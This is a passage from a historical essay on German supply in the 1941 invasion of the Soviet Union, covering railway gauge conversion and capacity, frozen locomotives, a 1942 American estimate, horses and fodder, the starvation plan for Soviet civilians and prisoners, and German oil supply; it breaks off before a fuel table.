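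Converting a line also stopped traffic on it. When Army Group North ordered the Pskov–Leningrad line converted in late September, it first had to stockpile supplies to cover the interruption. For that reason the Germans left most of the northern lines in broad gauge during the first weeks and converted them gradually. They could run trains on the broad-gauge lines only where they had captured Soviet locomotives, since nobody could change the gauge of a locomotive. Wagons were easier to convert, and the Reichsbahn built workshop trains with lifting gear that could change a Soviet freight wagon to standard gauge in a few minutes. According to Davie, however, Soviet wagons were too large for the tunnels and platforms of the German network even after conversion, so a wagon that worked between Brest and Minsk could not go to Germany for its next load.

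Where the gauge changed, labourers had to move every load from one train to another by hand or crane. *Deutsche Reichsbahn*, an article on Feldgrau, a website about the German armed forces, notes that Germany had already built two transfer yards, near Brest and at Przemyśl, to receive Soviet deliveries under the 1939 pact. Both became important railway centres during the invasion.

### How many trains a line can carry

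After conversion, a German train can travel along the line. How many can do so each day depends mostly on equipment beside the track.

Trains cannot steer around each other, and they take a long time to stop. A railway therefore divides each line into blocks and allows only one train into a block at a time. On single track, trains going in opposite directions can pass only at sidings, so a pair of trains, one each way, occupies the stretch between two sidings for

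2 × (running time + time to pass and clear the line).

Suppose the sidings are 20 km apart and trains run at 25 km an hour, the usual speed on Soviet railways. A train takes 48 minutes to get from one siding to the next. If passing and clearing take another 12 minutes, each pair of trains, one in each direction, needs two hours, and the line can carry 12 pairs a day. If one siding is out of use, the gap grows to 40 km and capacity falls to between six and seven pairs a day.

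On double track, trains don't have to wait for oncoming traffic, but each must still wait until the train in front has left the next block. With the same distances and speeds, a train can enter every hour, which gives 24 pairs a day. If signals and telephones allow 5 km blocks, and if trains run at 50 km an hour and clearing takes four minutes, a train can enter every ten minutes, which gives 144 pairs a day.

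These examples use assumed times, but they reproduce Davie's figures of 12 pairs of trains a day for a single line restored by the military, 24 for a restored double line, and 72 or 144 for double lines in Germany. Without telephones, the staff at one station can't know whether a train has reached the next station, so they have to keep trains far apart.

Steam locomotives also limit traffic, because a train has to change locomotives at each depot along the line. Each locomotive hauls trains from its home depot to the next one, about 80 km away, takes on water and goes back. Adding one more daily train therefore takes another locomotive at every depot. Each depot provides coal, water, sand and grease, and has a workshop, a covered shed and a turntable or triangle of track for turning locomotives.

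If a locomotive makes two round trips a day, running 24 train pairs a day takes 12 working locomotives in each section. The 1,070 km from the Polish border to Moscow contain about 13 sections, so the whole line needs about 160. If four of the 12 at one depot break down, traffic on the entire line falls to 16 pairs a day, however many locomotives are available at other depots.

Slow unloading also limits how many trains a station can receive. With 24 arrivals a day, eight sidings are constantly full if each train takes eight hours to unload, and sixteen are full if it takes sixteen hours. A station with too few sidings soon has trains waiting on the main line. Slow unloading also makes the empty wagons late for their next load.

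A German train usually had 90 axles and carried 450 tonnes net. Soviet trains were longer and carried about 650 tonnes. German loads varied with the cargo, and a fuel train carried only 335 tonnes, calculated from a note in Halder's diary. Troops moved on the same track as supplies. An infantry division filled 70 trains, so moving one occupied a restored double line for almost three days, during which no supplies could come through.

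### Railheads and traffic

Maps in Army Group Centre's files, which Davie consulted, show how far supply trains could travel.

| Date in 1941 | Main line from Brest | Second line, through Lida |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Unloading at Baranovichi; trains can go on to Minsk in broad gauge and unload there | |
| 31 July | Unloading at Orsha | Broad gauge, unloading at Polotsk |
| 28 August | Standard gauge, unloading at Smolensk | Broad gauge, unloading at Vitebsk |

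On 8 August, the general of railway engineers reported that his troops had converted 16,148 km of track. That is about 340 km a day since the invasion began. Of this track, 4,414 km lay behind Army Group Centre. A double line from the border to Moscow needs only 2,140 km, so Davie concludes that there was enough standard gauge to support the advance.

The total of 16,148 km may be too high. It leaves almost 12,000 km for the other two army groups, but Bork says that conversion in the north had barely begun at that stage. Some of the total may be track that the troops had repaired in broad gauge. This uncertainty matters little for the line to Smolensk, because the army group's own map shows it in standard gauge by the end of August.

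Train traffic lagged well behind the conversion of the track. The three army groups were to receive 72 trains a day between them. According to the CIA article, Halder's diary records only 30 or 40 a day arriving towards the end of July, and an average of 59 by 11 September. If each train carried 450 tonnes, the September trains brought 26,600 of the 32,000 tonnes the armies needed each day. In the autumn, Army Group Centre also received too few trains to supply the front while building up stocks for a new offensive.

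Eugen Kreidler, whom Davie cites, interviewed former railway officials after the war to reconstruct the traffic across the border. The officials had aimed for 100 to 170 train pairs a day in 1941, but traffic averaged 47.5 pairs a day in the last four weeks of the year. In the following years, about two-thirds of the trains carried military traffic. If the share was the same in December 1941, about 32 military trains crossed each day. Even if all of them carried supplies, they would have brought about 14,000 tonnes a day.

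On 3 December, Halder wrote of 122 trains a day in the east. The figure may include trains that ran entirely inside occupied territory, or it may come from a plan.

### The weak lines of eastern Poland

Much of the shortfall began close to the old border. Before the war, Poland had distrusted the double-track lines towards Moscow and St Petersburg, and had torn them up for 70 km on its side of the Soviet frontier. The region was poor and agricultural, with worn track and little traffic, except around Lvov. When the Soviet Union annexed it in 1939, railwaymen had to convert 4,900 km of single-track line and 1,800 km of double-track line to broad gauge. They had not finished by the summer of 1941, and three sections of standard gauge still interrupted the route near Kovel.

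In July 1940, the Red Army's transport chief rated the line from Brest to Minsk at 72 train pairs a day, but Davie finds that much of the capacity in that plan didn't yet exist. The main line to Minsk could take 30 trains a day, and the Soviet government intended to raise this to 48 by 1942. In February 1941, the government was still planning a building programme with 128,000 workers for the whole region.

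On the German side, the Otto programme expanded the border lines to their theoretical capacity of 396 train pairs a day. It was a faster replacement for a three-year scheme that would have provided 438 across occupied Poland, according to *German Railways in the East*, a forum post by Der Alte Fritz (2014). Feldgrau reports that the number of trains actually moving east each day rose from 84 in 1939 to 220 in June 1941. Even 220 was far more than the lines beyond the border could take. Davie calls the weak stretch from Brest to Minsk the "Polish Gap".

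The German plan required 24 train pairs a day on a line that had carried 30 in peacetime. The railway troops therefore had to restore four-fifths of its capacity within weeks, after the retreating Red Army had done its best to wreck it.

According to Bork, the Soviets had also kept a strip east of the border rivers free of marshalling yards, workshops and places to unload troops, so that an invader would find nothing useful there. Trains could only pass through, and the Germans had nowhere nearby to put a wagon that broke down or a train that arrived out of turn. Bork adds that the strip caused the Germans trouble again when they retreated.

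### Fast lines, strong lines and the men who ran them

The railway troops tried to stay within seven days of the advancing armies, so they left telephones, signals and engine depots to the field and civilian directorates.

The directorates could not do the work. The civilian directorate for the centre started in Brest with 60 men and no telephones. It had no maps of the routes, so it sent locomotives out for several days in each direction to find out what was there. In September the SS murdered the directorate's entire printing staff as part of its killing of Jews. On 4 December Halder complained that the railways had 10 men for each kilometre instead of 16, and that only one of the 10 was German. The others were mostly local railwaymen. Bork praises their skill and willingness to work, and credits Latvians and Estonians with much of the success in the north.

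Davie thinks the army made matters worse by running the railway itself. He compares its methods with practices that Hermann Haupt, a civil engineer, had ended on the Union's railways in the American Civil War. Haupt forbade officers to hold up trains, and ordered locomotives to leave on time even if their wagons were still full. In 1941, Army Group Centre's transport officer did not realise until August that he could reach 24 trains a day only if they were unloaded at the end of the journey. On 3 August Halder was waiting for several ammunition trains that had gone missing. Weapons and Warfare reports that the Luftwaffe put machine-gunners on its own supply trains to stop German soldiers taking the cargo.

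These stories are good evidence of disorder, but they don't show how many fewer trains ran each day because of it. The choice to build quickly is also easier to defend than Davie's account suggests. The truck fleet could fully supply the armies only to about 280 km from the railhead. Smolensk is more than 300 km beyond Minsk, so if the railway troops had stopped to build a strong line to Minsk, the trucks could not have fully supplied the armies at Smolensk. The armies needed a railhead close behind the front and a strong line leading to it, but there were too few railway troops to provide both.

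According to Bork, a line further north, from Nevel through Velikiye Luki to Rzhev, could have relieved the main route behind Army Group Centre. The chief of supply repeatedly asked for it, but it stayed closed for lack of men and materials, so three armies and two panzer groups continued to depend on the line through Smolensk to Vyazma.

### What the Soviets took away and what they wrecked

The Germans would have needed to convert less track if they had captured enough Soviet trains. To keep the trains from escaping, they attacked railway junctions far behind the front from the air, and in several places sent ground troops as well. Most of the trains still got away. In the north, Bork records that the Germans captured about 30 broad-gauge locomotives east of the Dvina. At Odessa, railwaymen laid track inside a floating dock, drove locomotives into it and had it towed out to sea.

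Davie puts Soviet losses at about 2,000 locomotives, many of them unserviceable, from a fleet that numbered 24,200 in 1938. In the same passage he writes that the Soviet Union lost 15 per cent of its locomotives. The figures don't agree:

2,000 ÷ 24,200 = 8.3 per cent,

and a loss of 15 per cent comes to about 3,600 locomotives. Weapons and Warfare quotes the railway historian J. N. Westwood, who wrote that by 1943 the length of line in Soviet hands had fallen by 40 per cent and the number of locomotives by 15. Davie uses the same pair of percentages and cites Westwood's work elsewhere in his article. The 15 per cent is therefore probably the decline by 1943 from all causes, and the 2,000 the number the Germans captured or overran during the retreat. For 1941, about 8 per cent is the better figure.

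Either way, the Soviet railways had more locomotives per kilometre than before. With 60 per cent of the line, they had about 50 per cent more if they kept 92 per cent of the locomotives, and about 40 per cent more if they kept 85 per cent. They used the locomotives to carry factories to the Urals, new divisions to the front and the Far Eastern armies to the west. According to Weapons and Warfare, traffic grew so heavy that drivers sometimes ignored the signals and followed one another almost nose to tail.

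Soviet railwaymen destroyed whatever they could not move. The Germans sent special detachments ahead to seize the bridges at Kaunas and across the Dvina, but succeeded only at Dvinsk, and only partly. In Estonia the Soviets used track rippers, machines that tore up the line as they travelled along it, and ruined about 30 km of the route from Tallinn to Narva together with its water stations. The Soviets also blew up the bridge at Narva, so the Germans had to carry supplies across the gap by cable.

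The worst damage was to the depots. A crew can re-lay torn-up track in days, but rebuilding a depot takes pumps, machine tools, pipes and a roof. Davie estimates that each destroyed depot put 100 km of line out of use. This seems overstated, because German trains ran past wrecked depots during the summer. But nobody could service their locomotives properly, which caused problems once the frost came.

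Bork's dates for Army Group North show repairs falling behind as the destruction became more systematic. At the eight places he lists up to Pskov, the first train came a median of seven days after German troops arrived. At 13 places on the later advance towards Leningrad, the median was 15 days, and at Staraya Russa the gap was 52 days.

### The locomotives freeze

By February 1942, at least 70 per cent of the German locomotives in the east were out of service. Feldgrau puts the figure at 70 to 80 per cent, and adds that even among locomotives prepared for winter, only one in five was working in late 1941.

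The design of German locomotives was part of the problem. Papers Past's *Transport Problem*, a wartime New Zealand newspaper item based on The Times of London, reports German industrialists' explanation that the locomotives were too heavy for Russian track and had water pumps and air brakes on the outside, where the frost reached them. German railwaymen later got better results by removing the delicate parts, according to Feldgrau.

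Davie considers the depots more important. A railway normally kept about three-quarters of its locomotives under cover at night. Few sheds were left in the occupied territory, so most locomotives stood outside, and the depots had damaged water supplies and no proper workshops. Soviet water stations were also further apart than German ones, because Soviet locomotives had larger tanks, so a German locomotive might run short of water between stations. The water could also damage it. On one line in Ukraine, each of the 11 watering points needed a different chemical additive to keep scale out of the boilers.

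The cold also broke fixed equipment. At Pskov, ten locomotives stood idle for days because frost had damaged the turntables. Army Group North needed about 30 trains a day around the turn of the year and at times got fewer than ten. On the line from Brest through Minsk to Smolensk, eight military supply trains a day ran in February 1942, according to Feldgrau. If a line carries 24 trains a day, 70 per cent of its locomotives fail, and traffic falls in proportion, about seven trains a day are left. That is close to Feldgrau's eight, but the match may be partly luck, because frozen switches also stopped trains and there is no exact count from before the frost.

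The collapse came too late to explain the shortages of July and August. It had begun by the time the army halted before Moscow. Halder noted on 5 December that the Soviets had completely destroyed the repair shops and that the German locomotives could not stand the cold. But the 70 per cent figure is from February, two months after the halt.

In January, Hitler took the railways away from the army and gave them to the Ministry of Transport and Organisation Todt, the state construction organisation. They began a programme to rebuild engine depots and raise the main lines from 24 to 36 train pairs a day. In April the Gestapo arrested two senior railwaymen from the directorate for the centre and sent them to a concentration camp.

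### The American estimate of 1942

The American analysts who underestimated the wear on German trucks also judged, in a study finished in March 1942, that the Soviet rail gauge had caused no delay. The CIA article reconstructs how they reached this conclusion.

The analysts first worked out what the armies had needed. They divided the campaign into eight periods and seven kinds of activity, from heavy fighting to inactivity, and counted how many divisions spent how many days on each. They then estimated how much a division used in a day, which for an infantry division in heavy fighting was 1,364 short tons (a short ton is 0.9 tonnes), including 1,145 of ammunition.

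Next they asked how the Germans had dealt with the difference in gauge. They decided that the Germans would have converted the track rather than reload at the border, use adjustable axles, or exchange the wheel assemblies under the wagons. They calculated that 1,000 crews of 30 men would need no more than 20 days to convert the 25,000 km of line in use, and concluded that the gauge had not delayed supplies.

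To find the railway's capacity, they counted six double lines and four single ones. From experience in other countries, with some allowance for poor track and wartime conditions, they assumed 45 trains a day on each double line and 15 on each single one as far as the major bases. They subtracted 55 trains for reserves, the wounded, the sick and men on leave:

6 × 45 + 4 × 15 − 55 = 275 supply trains a day.

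Each train carried 480 short tons, a fifth of it for the railway's own use, so the lines could deliver about 106,000 short tons a day. Beyond the major bases, the study assumed 30 trains on a double line and 10 on a single one, which left 165 supply trains a day. It found shortages at the major bases in only two of the periods, but at the advanced railheads in every period with rail traffic, and assumed that trucks had made up the difference. It estimated that the Germans needed about 162,300 wagons, or a tenth of those in occupied Europe. It mentioned that skilled staff might have been a problem, but did not examine this further.

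| | American estimate | Halder's diary |
|---|---|---|
| German divisions at the start | 195 | 141 |
| Supply trains a day | 275 | 30–40 in late July, 59 in September |
| Ammunition a day, first half of August | 66,082 short tons | 8,220 short tons |
| Fuel needed a day, late September | 6,525 short tons | 11,100 short tons |

The train figure is almost five times too high for September and seven to nine times too high for late July. Overestimating the capacity of each line explains only part of the error. With Davie's figures of 24 train pairs for a restored double line and 12 for a single one, the same ten lines would carry 192 train pairs, or 137 after the deduction for personnel. That is still more than twice the September traffic. The analysts had assumed that each line had enough locomotives, staff and sidings along its whole length. They also deducted too much for personnel, so correcting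 that deduction widens the gap between their estimate and the actual traffic.

The ammunition figure was about eight times too high because the analysts applied American army rates of fire to German weapons and assumed that the divisions stayed close to full strength. By their estimate, one infantry division in heavy fighting needed almost twice as much each day as Friedrich Paulus requested for the equivalent of ten divisions in 1942, when his army was surrounded at Stalingrad and hoping to be supplied by air.

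The analysts greatly overestimated both demand and capacity. The two estimates were roughly equal, so the analysts found only temporary and local shortages. According to the CIA article, this conclusion was broadly right, but that is weak support for the method because the analysts reached it only when their overestimates offset each other.

The analysts, if anything, overestimated the labour needed to convert the track, at 24 man-days per kilometre. In March 1941, Halder had expected a railway battalion to convert 20 km a day. The CIA article takes a battalion to mean about 200 working men, which gives 10 man-days per kilometre. At that rate, 17 battalions could have converted track as fast as the general of railway engineers reported in August. The analysts' mistake was to infer from the quick conversion that supplies had not been delayed.

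### How much the gauge itself mattered

The difference in gauge did real harm in July. On 2 August, Halder put the shortage and bad condition of Soviet locomotives and wagons first among the reasons for the poor rail service. If the gauge had been the same, the Germans could have used their own trains instead, and the crews converting the track could have repaired telephones and water pumps.

However, a common gauge would have saved less time than this suggests. German trains would still have had to wait for destroyed bridges to be replaced, which took an average of 15 days per bridge in the north, and crews could convert the track behind a bridge during the wait. Beyond Brest, the trains would have entered a line that carried 30 trains a day under Soviet operation.

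The north offers a partial comparison, because the Germans kept many lines there in broad gauge during the advance. According to Bork, 1,638 supply trains brought Army Group North 821,000 tonnes from 20 July to 21 October, or about 8,700 tonnes a day. Its 30 divisions needed about 7,100 tonnes a day at the average rate for the whole invading force. Bork was a transport officer and inclined to praise the railwaymen, and the army group also had ports, rivers and friendlier local staff. Still, it got roughly what it needed despite the mixture of gauges.

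Behind Army Group Centre, standard gauge had reached Smolensk by 28 August, five weeks before the offensive towards Moscow. After that, the gauge can explain little of the shortage on the main line. Traffic across the border averaged 47.5 train pairs a day at the end of 1941 and 108 during 1942, after the Germans had started to rebuild depots and strengthen the track. Some of the rise came from warmer weather, but none of it required a further change of gauge on the lines already converted. The 1942 average was still little more than half the 200 pairs a day that the railway authorities wanted.

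## Horses, fodder and food taken from the occupied land

The trains that reached the German armies in the summer of 1941 could barely carry enough ammunition and fuel, and planners had left little room for bread or hay. They expected soldiers and horses to eat what Soviet farms produced. In May 1941, they accepted that tens of millions of Soviet people would starve as a result.

### Why most of the army walked

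Published counts of the horses used in the invasion range from about 600,000 to 750,000. The best-supported figure is 625,000, which Megargee takes from the German official history. Perry gives a maximum of 750,000 horses and mules in a popular article without notes for Warfare History Network.

The strength of a single division helps to choose between them. Panzerworld's *Horses in the German Army* reproduces a German staff document of 1939 that gives an infantry division 17,895 men and this transport:

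| Part of the division | Horses | Horse-drawn vehicles | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three infantry regiments | 1,425 | 399 | 0 |
| Artillery | 1,318 | 175 | 75 |
| Supply, baggage and other services | 1,056 | 295 | 418 |
| Signals | 652 | 80 | 27 |
| Staff, reconnaissance, engineers, anti-tank and replacement units | 347 | 42 | 149 |
| Total | 4,798 | 991 | 669 |

Intelligence Bulletin's *German Horse Cavalry and Transport* (1946), a US Army article, gives slightly more, about 5,300 horses and 1,100 horse-drawn vehicles per division. If 33 of the 135 divisions in the supply plan were motorised, the other 102 had between 489,000 and 541,000 horses. If the army had 625,000 horses in total, roughly 84,000 to 136,000 were left for units outside the divisions. If it had 750,000, more than 200,000 were left, which seems too many because those units moved mostly by truck.

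The infantry regiments had no trucks. Their soldiers walked, and wagons carried their equipment and often their packs. The artillery averaged seven or eight horses per horse-drawn vehicle, including riding horses, and a heavy gun needed 10 to 16.

Trucks, petrol and rubber were scarce, but horses were easier to get. The army bought them in Hungary, took up to half the stock of German farmers and breeders, and at times drew 4,000 a week from Poland. According to Intelligence Bulletin, the army could not keep its motor vehicles in the east supplied and repaired, so in 1943 it cut an infantry division's vehicles there from about 950 to 400 and raised its horses to about 6,300.

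### The gap between the tanks and the infantry

Davie (2021), in *The Economics and Logistics of Horse-drawn Armies*, finds that horse-drawn armies usually marched less than 30 km a day, and that this changed little over three centuries. Armies that covered more ground did so by marching on more days of the week. He rates the standard German army wagons of 1940 at 40 km a day, but a division also had to rest its horses and fight.

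In the supply plan, Minsk was about 400 km from the border. Marching 30 km a day without a rest day, the infantry would have arrived in a little over 13 days, on about 5 July. German tanks entered the city a week earlier, on 28 June. Much of the infantry fell further behind because it had to fight around Belostok on the way.

The gap between the panzer groups and the marching infantry mattered because a panzer group had enough vehicles to drive around a Soviet army but too few infantrymen to hold a ring around it. Until the marching divisions arrived, the tank and motorised divisions could not advance, because they had to stop the trapped troops from breaking out and other Soviet forces from breaking in. If they left early, the trapped troops could escape. At Smolensk in July, the panzer groups left an opening east of the city for more than a week, and part of the encircled Soviet force escaped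 across the Dnieper.

The encirclements still succeeded. By Megargee's figures, the Germans had killed or captured more than 400,000 Soviet soldiers in the central sector alone by 1 July. But because their infantry was slow, they lost time and took fewer prisoners than they might have, at a stage when the plan depended on destroying the Soviet armies quickly. Holding the tanks back would have kept the German army together but given the Soviet armies time to retreat.

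The marching columns also held up the supply trucks, because their horses clogged the roads behind the panzers, as Perry describes.

### What the horses ate

A horse on dry fodder eats about 10 kg of oats, hay and straw a day, according to Davie. This is a general figure for horse-drawn armies, not the German ration of 1941. At that rate, an infantry division with 4,798 horses would need 48 tonnes a day. A division with the 5,300 horses listed in Intelligence Bulletin would need 53 tonnes, close to Perry's estimate of 53 tons. The American analysts of 1942, whose study CIA reviews, estimated 38 short tons (34 tonnes), partly because they assumed a division had only about 800 horse-drawn vehicles.

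For the whole invasion force, the need is

625,000 × 10 kg = 6,250 tonnes a day,

or 14 trains of 450 tonnes. The supply plan provided 72 trains a day for everything, so fodder would have filled almost a fifth of them. When only 30 or 40 trains were arriving in late July, it would have filled between a third and a half. The real share would have been higher still, because loose hay fills a railway wagon long before it reaches the weight limit.

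Halder's diary shows how little rail capacity was left for fodder and food. In the first half of August the armies used 340 trainloads of ammunition in 15 days, or 23 a day, and in late September they needed 30 trainloads of fuel a day. That makes 53 trains a day, and an average of 59 were arriving. The figures are from different weeks, so the sum is only a rough guide, but the remaining six trains could not have carried even the fodder. The 3 million soldiers ate another 3,400 tonnes a day, at the ration of about 1.1 kg a man that the American analysts assumed. Fodder and food together would have needed 21 trains a day.

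Beyond the railhead, fodder was even harder to move. The trucks could deliver 22,500 tonnes a day over 400 km if all of them were running, and hay and oats for the horses would have taken more than a quarter of that. Horse-drawn wagons could not replace the trucks over such distances. The German army's light wagon carried 750 kg behind two horses, which ate 20 kg a day between them. At 40 km a day, counting the return trip, the team ate 1 kg of fodder for every kilometre between the railhead and the troops:

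| Distance from railhead | Days for the round trip | Fodder eaten by the team | Share of the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 2 | 40 kg | 5% |
| 145 km | 7 | 145 kg | 19% |
| 400 km | 20 | 400 kg | 53% |

Perry reports that German planners in the First World War set the limit for horse-drawn supply at 25 miles (40 km) from the railhead, because beyond that fodder crowded out other supplies. In the Second World War, some infantry got 90 miles (145 km) from the railhead. The wagons were also slow and small. A 5-tonne truck driving 300 km a day did the work of 50 wagons drawn by 100 horses. Horses also had to eat on days they spent waiting for supplies, while a parked truck burned no fuel.

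### Grass, oats and the autumn

In summer the horses could eat grass. According to Davie, each horse needed 25 kg of cut grass a day, but troops could collect it within about 10 km. He calculates that this took roughly a third of the effort of hauling dry fodder 140 km. Armies fed their horses this way from May to August and switched to dry fodder in September, so the horses lost their easiest source of food just as Typhoon began.

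Grass alone could not keep a working horse fit, even in July. A horse doing heavy work needed up to 12 pounds (5.4 kg) of grain a day. For 625,000 horses, that comes to as much as 3,400 tonnes a day, or seven to eight trains, even if the troops found all the hay and grass locally.

Perry writes that in one summer month of 1941 the Germans took 112 tons of oats and 768 tons of hay from Russian farms. The article does not name the unit, but these amounts are far too small for the whole army and would fit one infantry division, which needed about 1,440 tonnes of fodder a month. If so, the division found about 60 per cent of its fodder by weight on nearby farms, but only about a seventh of the oats its horses needed for heavy work, and the horses went without the rest unless it came by rail.

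Army Group Centre, the largest German force, crossed Belorussia, where oats for its horses were hard to find. Georg Kankrin, a Russian army supply official who published a study of military economics in 1820, calculated that a corps of 30,000 men could live off its surroundings for a day or two if more than 35 people lived on each square kilometre. He classed Belorussia as thinly populated and "very poor on the whole", and wrote that armies there had to bring their supplies with them and "must not be too large". The population had grown a great deal by 1941, so the region no longer fell below his threshold, but he had rated Ukraine as better country for an army.

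An army living off the land also does better while it keeps moving. Clausewitz, whom Davie quotes, thought that a district could feed troops numbering three or four times its own population for several days, if it had not housed troops before. After Smolensk, Army Group Centre made no further advance on Moscow for more than a month, while its horses used up the fodder in the same district.

### How the horses died

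Megargee writes that horses were already wearing out in the first month, and that the army had too few replacements. The published accounts contain no consistent monthly figures for losses, but the winter was clearly the worst period. *German Soldier with His Horse in the Winter of 1941/42* (2019), an anonymous blog post, puts the losses of Army Group Centre at about 1,000 a day. Perry gives 1,000 a day for the German army as a whole, which is probably an average over several years, since he also estimates that about 1.5 million horses died during the war.

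Another widely repeated figure is that 179,000 German horses died in December 1941 and January 1942, about 2,900 a day and more than a quarter of the number that began the invasion. This is consistent with 1,000 a day for Army Group Centre if the other army groups lost horses at a similar rate.

The causes of the horse losses reinforced one another. Underfed horses tired sooner, sweated, stood in the damp or cold at night and caught pneumonia. Mites spread mange through crowded stables. Many horses had no winter shoes, so they slipped on the ice and broke their legs. Others died of shell wounds or heart attacks. Perry quotes a report in which Wagner called the situation of the horses north of Moscow very serious and the lack of forage distressing.

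The heavy draught breeds from western and central Europe did worst. They needed more fodder than small horses, suffered in the cold and made good targets for aircraft. But only strong horses could pull the heavy guns, so an artillery regiment that lost its heavy horses could not replace them with lighter ones.

A few horse deaths could stop many teams. If a tenth of the horses in a regiment die at random, nearly half of its six-horse teams lose at least one animal. The drivers can make up full teams from the survivors, but this takes time, and the horses need to get used to working together. According to the blog post, divisions rarely had more than 150 horses in reserve, about 3 per cent of their strength, and veterinary hospitals with room for about 500 often had to treat 2,000 to 3,000.

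The railway could carry few replacement horses. Six horses filled a wagon, and a train carried about 350. Replacing 1,000 horses a day would have taken three of the 31 trains a day that Army Group Centre was receiving at the end of November. So the army marched many replacements to the front, and they ate fodder all the way and arrived tired.

Soldiers began using the small local horses, which they called panje horses, with light carts and sledges. These horses had hard hooves, tolerated the cold and could live on birch twigs or roof thatch. They kept food and ammunition moving when trucks had frozen or sunk in the mud. But they could not pull heavy artillery, so a division that depended on them might have to leave its heavy guns behind even if it could feed its men.

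Horses alone do not explain why the German offensive failed. The Red Army still had almost 800,000 horses in its field forces in January 1945, as Davie points out, and it drew 65 per cent of its food from the surrounding land. Its offensives started from depots close to a railway, and horse-drawn columns carried enough supplies for about the next 12 days. But the German infantry in 1941 had to keep marching for months.

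### The plan to feed the army from Soviet land

On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion, General Thomas's economic office met the state secretaries, the senior officials of several German ministries. The minutes, published as *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941), begin by stating that Germany can continue the war only if it feeds all its armed forces from Russia in the war's third year, due to begin in September 1941. They add that people will undoubtedly starve if Germany takes what it needs.

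The planners expected tens of millions of people to die of hunger, and they continued planning. The German words for the number are *zig Millionen*, which *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* (Arnold and Lübbers, 2007) translates as "tens of millions". The English translation prepared for the Nuremberg trials gives the number as "many millions".

The reasoning came from Herbert Backe, state secretary in the food ministry. In January 1941 the armed forces' economic office recorded his view that Ukraine produced more food than it ate, while European Russia as a whole did not. Ukraine's surplus fed the cities and the poorer farming regions further north. If German forces cut off those deliveries, the army and Germany could use the surplus, and the people who had depended on it would starve. Guidelines of 23 May 1941 set this out.

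Megargee writes that the army wanted Soviet food because it knew its supply system could not bring enough forward. The food ministry also wanted supplies for German civilians, to avoid a repeat of the hunger that had damaged morale in the First World War. According to the minutes, the priority was to ship out oilseeds and oil cake, the residue from pressing them, and grain was secondary. The troops were expected to eat most of the meat and fat on the spot.

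The plan was a poor way to supply Army Group Centre, because the surplus grain was in the south and the army group was advancing towards Moscow, through the region Backe proposed to cut off from that surplus. Grain from Ukraine could reach the troops only by rail, on lines that already carried too little.

Historians disagree about how far this was a plan in the ordinary sense. Alex J. Kay ranks the meeting with the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where officials discussed the murder of the Jews. Arnold and Lübbers, who set out to rebut Kay's work, reply that nobody knows who attended, that the meeting was called mainly to settle questions of organisation, and that Backe used it to press his own radical demands. They accept that Backe worked out the starvation policy on Hitler's instructions, but dispute the part the armed forces played in it and how much it shaped events that summer.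 They also point out that Kay himself calls the policy a concept with no clear method behind it. The historian Johannes Hürter prefers the term "hunger calculus" to "hunger plan".

### What happened to civilians and prisoners

The economic historian Adam Tooze, interviewed for *The Nazi killing mentality*, argues that the plan never became fully operational. He considers starving 30 to 40 million people unrealistic because there were so few German troops behind the lines. To starve a city, an army needs soldiers to guard the roads around it and stop people from walking out to trade for food. The planners had seen part of this difficulty. The minutes of 2 May record a request for labour-service or reserve units to secure the vast areas between the main roads.

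Hunger killed enormous numbers of people where the Germans could control movement. Several hundred thousand civilians starved to death in besieged Leningrad during the first winter, and others starved in occupied cities such as Kharkov. Prisoners of war could not leave their camps to look for food, and the usual estimate is that about 3 million of them died over the whole war.

The shortage of trains does not account for these prisoners' deaths. German forces took more than 600,000 prisoners around Kiev in September and more than 685,000 in the opening battles of Typhoon. Feeding all of them a soldier's ration would have taken about 1,500 tonnes of food a day, or just over three trainloads, and a smaller ration would have kept them alive. Moving even that much to the camps would have been difficult in October, when the armies were short of supplies. But the German leadership had decided months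 earlier that it was not responsible for feeding the Soviet population, and had prepared accordingly.

### Whether the seizures helped the army

Living off the land eased the supply problem in 1941. Bringing all the food and fodder from Germany would have taken about 21 trains a day, and the armies could not have gone so far if those trains had displaced ammunition and fuel. Soldiers took enough hay, grass and meat locally to replace a large part of these shipments, but not all of them, because oats in particular were short.

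Feeding the army did not require starvation on the scale that Backe proposed. The soldiers' food and the oats for their horses came to about 6,800 tonnes a day, enough for 6 million people on army rations or 12 million on half rations. Taking that much would have caused severe hunger in a country at war, but the 30 to 40 million deaths that Tooze mentions also depended on shipping food to Germany and cutting off whole regions, neither of which helped the troops at the front.

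They also deprived the army of labour it needed. The understaffed railways depended on local men, and hungry men work badly or leave to find food. The prisoners who starved that autumn included men who could have unloaded trains and repaired track.

The farms lost horses and machinery they needed to produce the next harvest. Horses that the German army took to haul ammunition were no longer available for ploughing. According to Perry, the Soviet Union had 21 million horses in 1940 and 7.8 million in 1943. German requisitioning caused only part of these losses, because Soviet forces also used up horses and the retreating Soviet authorities moved or destroyed farm machinery.

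In the months before the halt at Moscow, the seizures probably helped German supply more than they harmed it, because partisans were still few and the army was eating a harvest that Soviet farmers had sown before the invasion. Megargee judges that the treatment of the occupied population eventually had serious strategic consequences for the Germans, and resistance behind the front tied down more troops as the war went on, but most of this came after 1941.

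## Fuel, ammunition and spare parts

German soldiers could take hay and meat from Soviet farms, but almost all their petrol, shells and engines had to come from outside the Soviet Union. They could run short because Germany did not have enough of these goods (a stock shortage) or because trains and trucks could not bring enough to the front from depots in Germany, Poland or Romania (a delivery shortage). Either could halt the troops, but better railways could have fixed only a delivery shortage, so the distinction affects how much of the failure to blame on transport.

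### Germany's oil in 1941

Germany had little crude oil but plenty of coal, from which it made most of its domestic fuel. The main method was hydrogenation (Krammer 1978, *Fueling the Third Reich*). A plant adds hydrogen to coal or tar at 200 to 700 times atmospheric pressure and 400 to 600°C, using a catalyst to help produce liquid fuel. The plants needed acres of pipes and very powerful compressors, so Germany could not raise output much within a single campaign. It produced about 5.7 million tonnes of oil in 1941, of which 4 million were synthetic.

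Romania was Germany's largest foreign supplier of oil. *Oil & War* (Goralski and Freeburg, 1987) gives its deliveries to Germany in November 1940 as 60,000 barrels a day, or about 3 million tonnes a year. The Soviet Union also sold oil to Germany, and the two countries set deliveries for April 1941 at 637,000 barrels, about a third of the Romanian rate. The invasion ended these deliveries.

These figures are fairly consistent. Goralski and Freeburg estimate that the German armed forces used more than 50 million barrels of oil in 1941, about three-quarters of what Germany could produce or import. That puts the total supply near 67 million barrels, or 9 million tonnes.

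Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption* gives the balance for the three fuels that mattered most to the army and air force, in thousands of tonnes:

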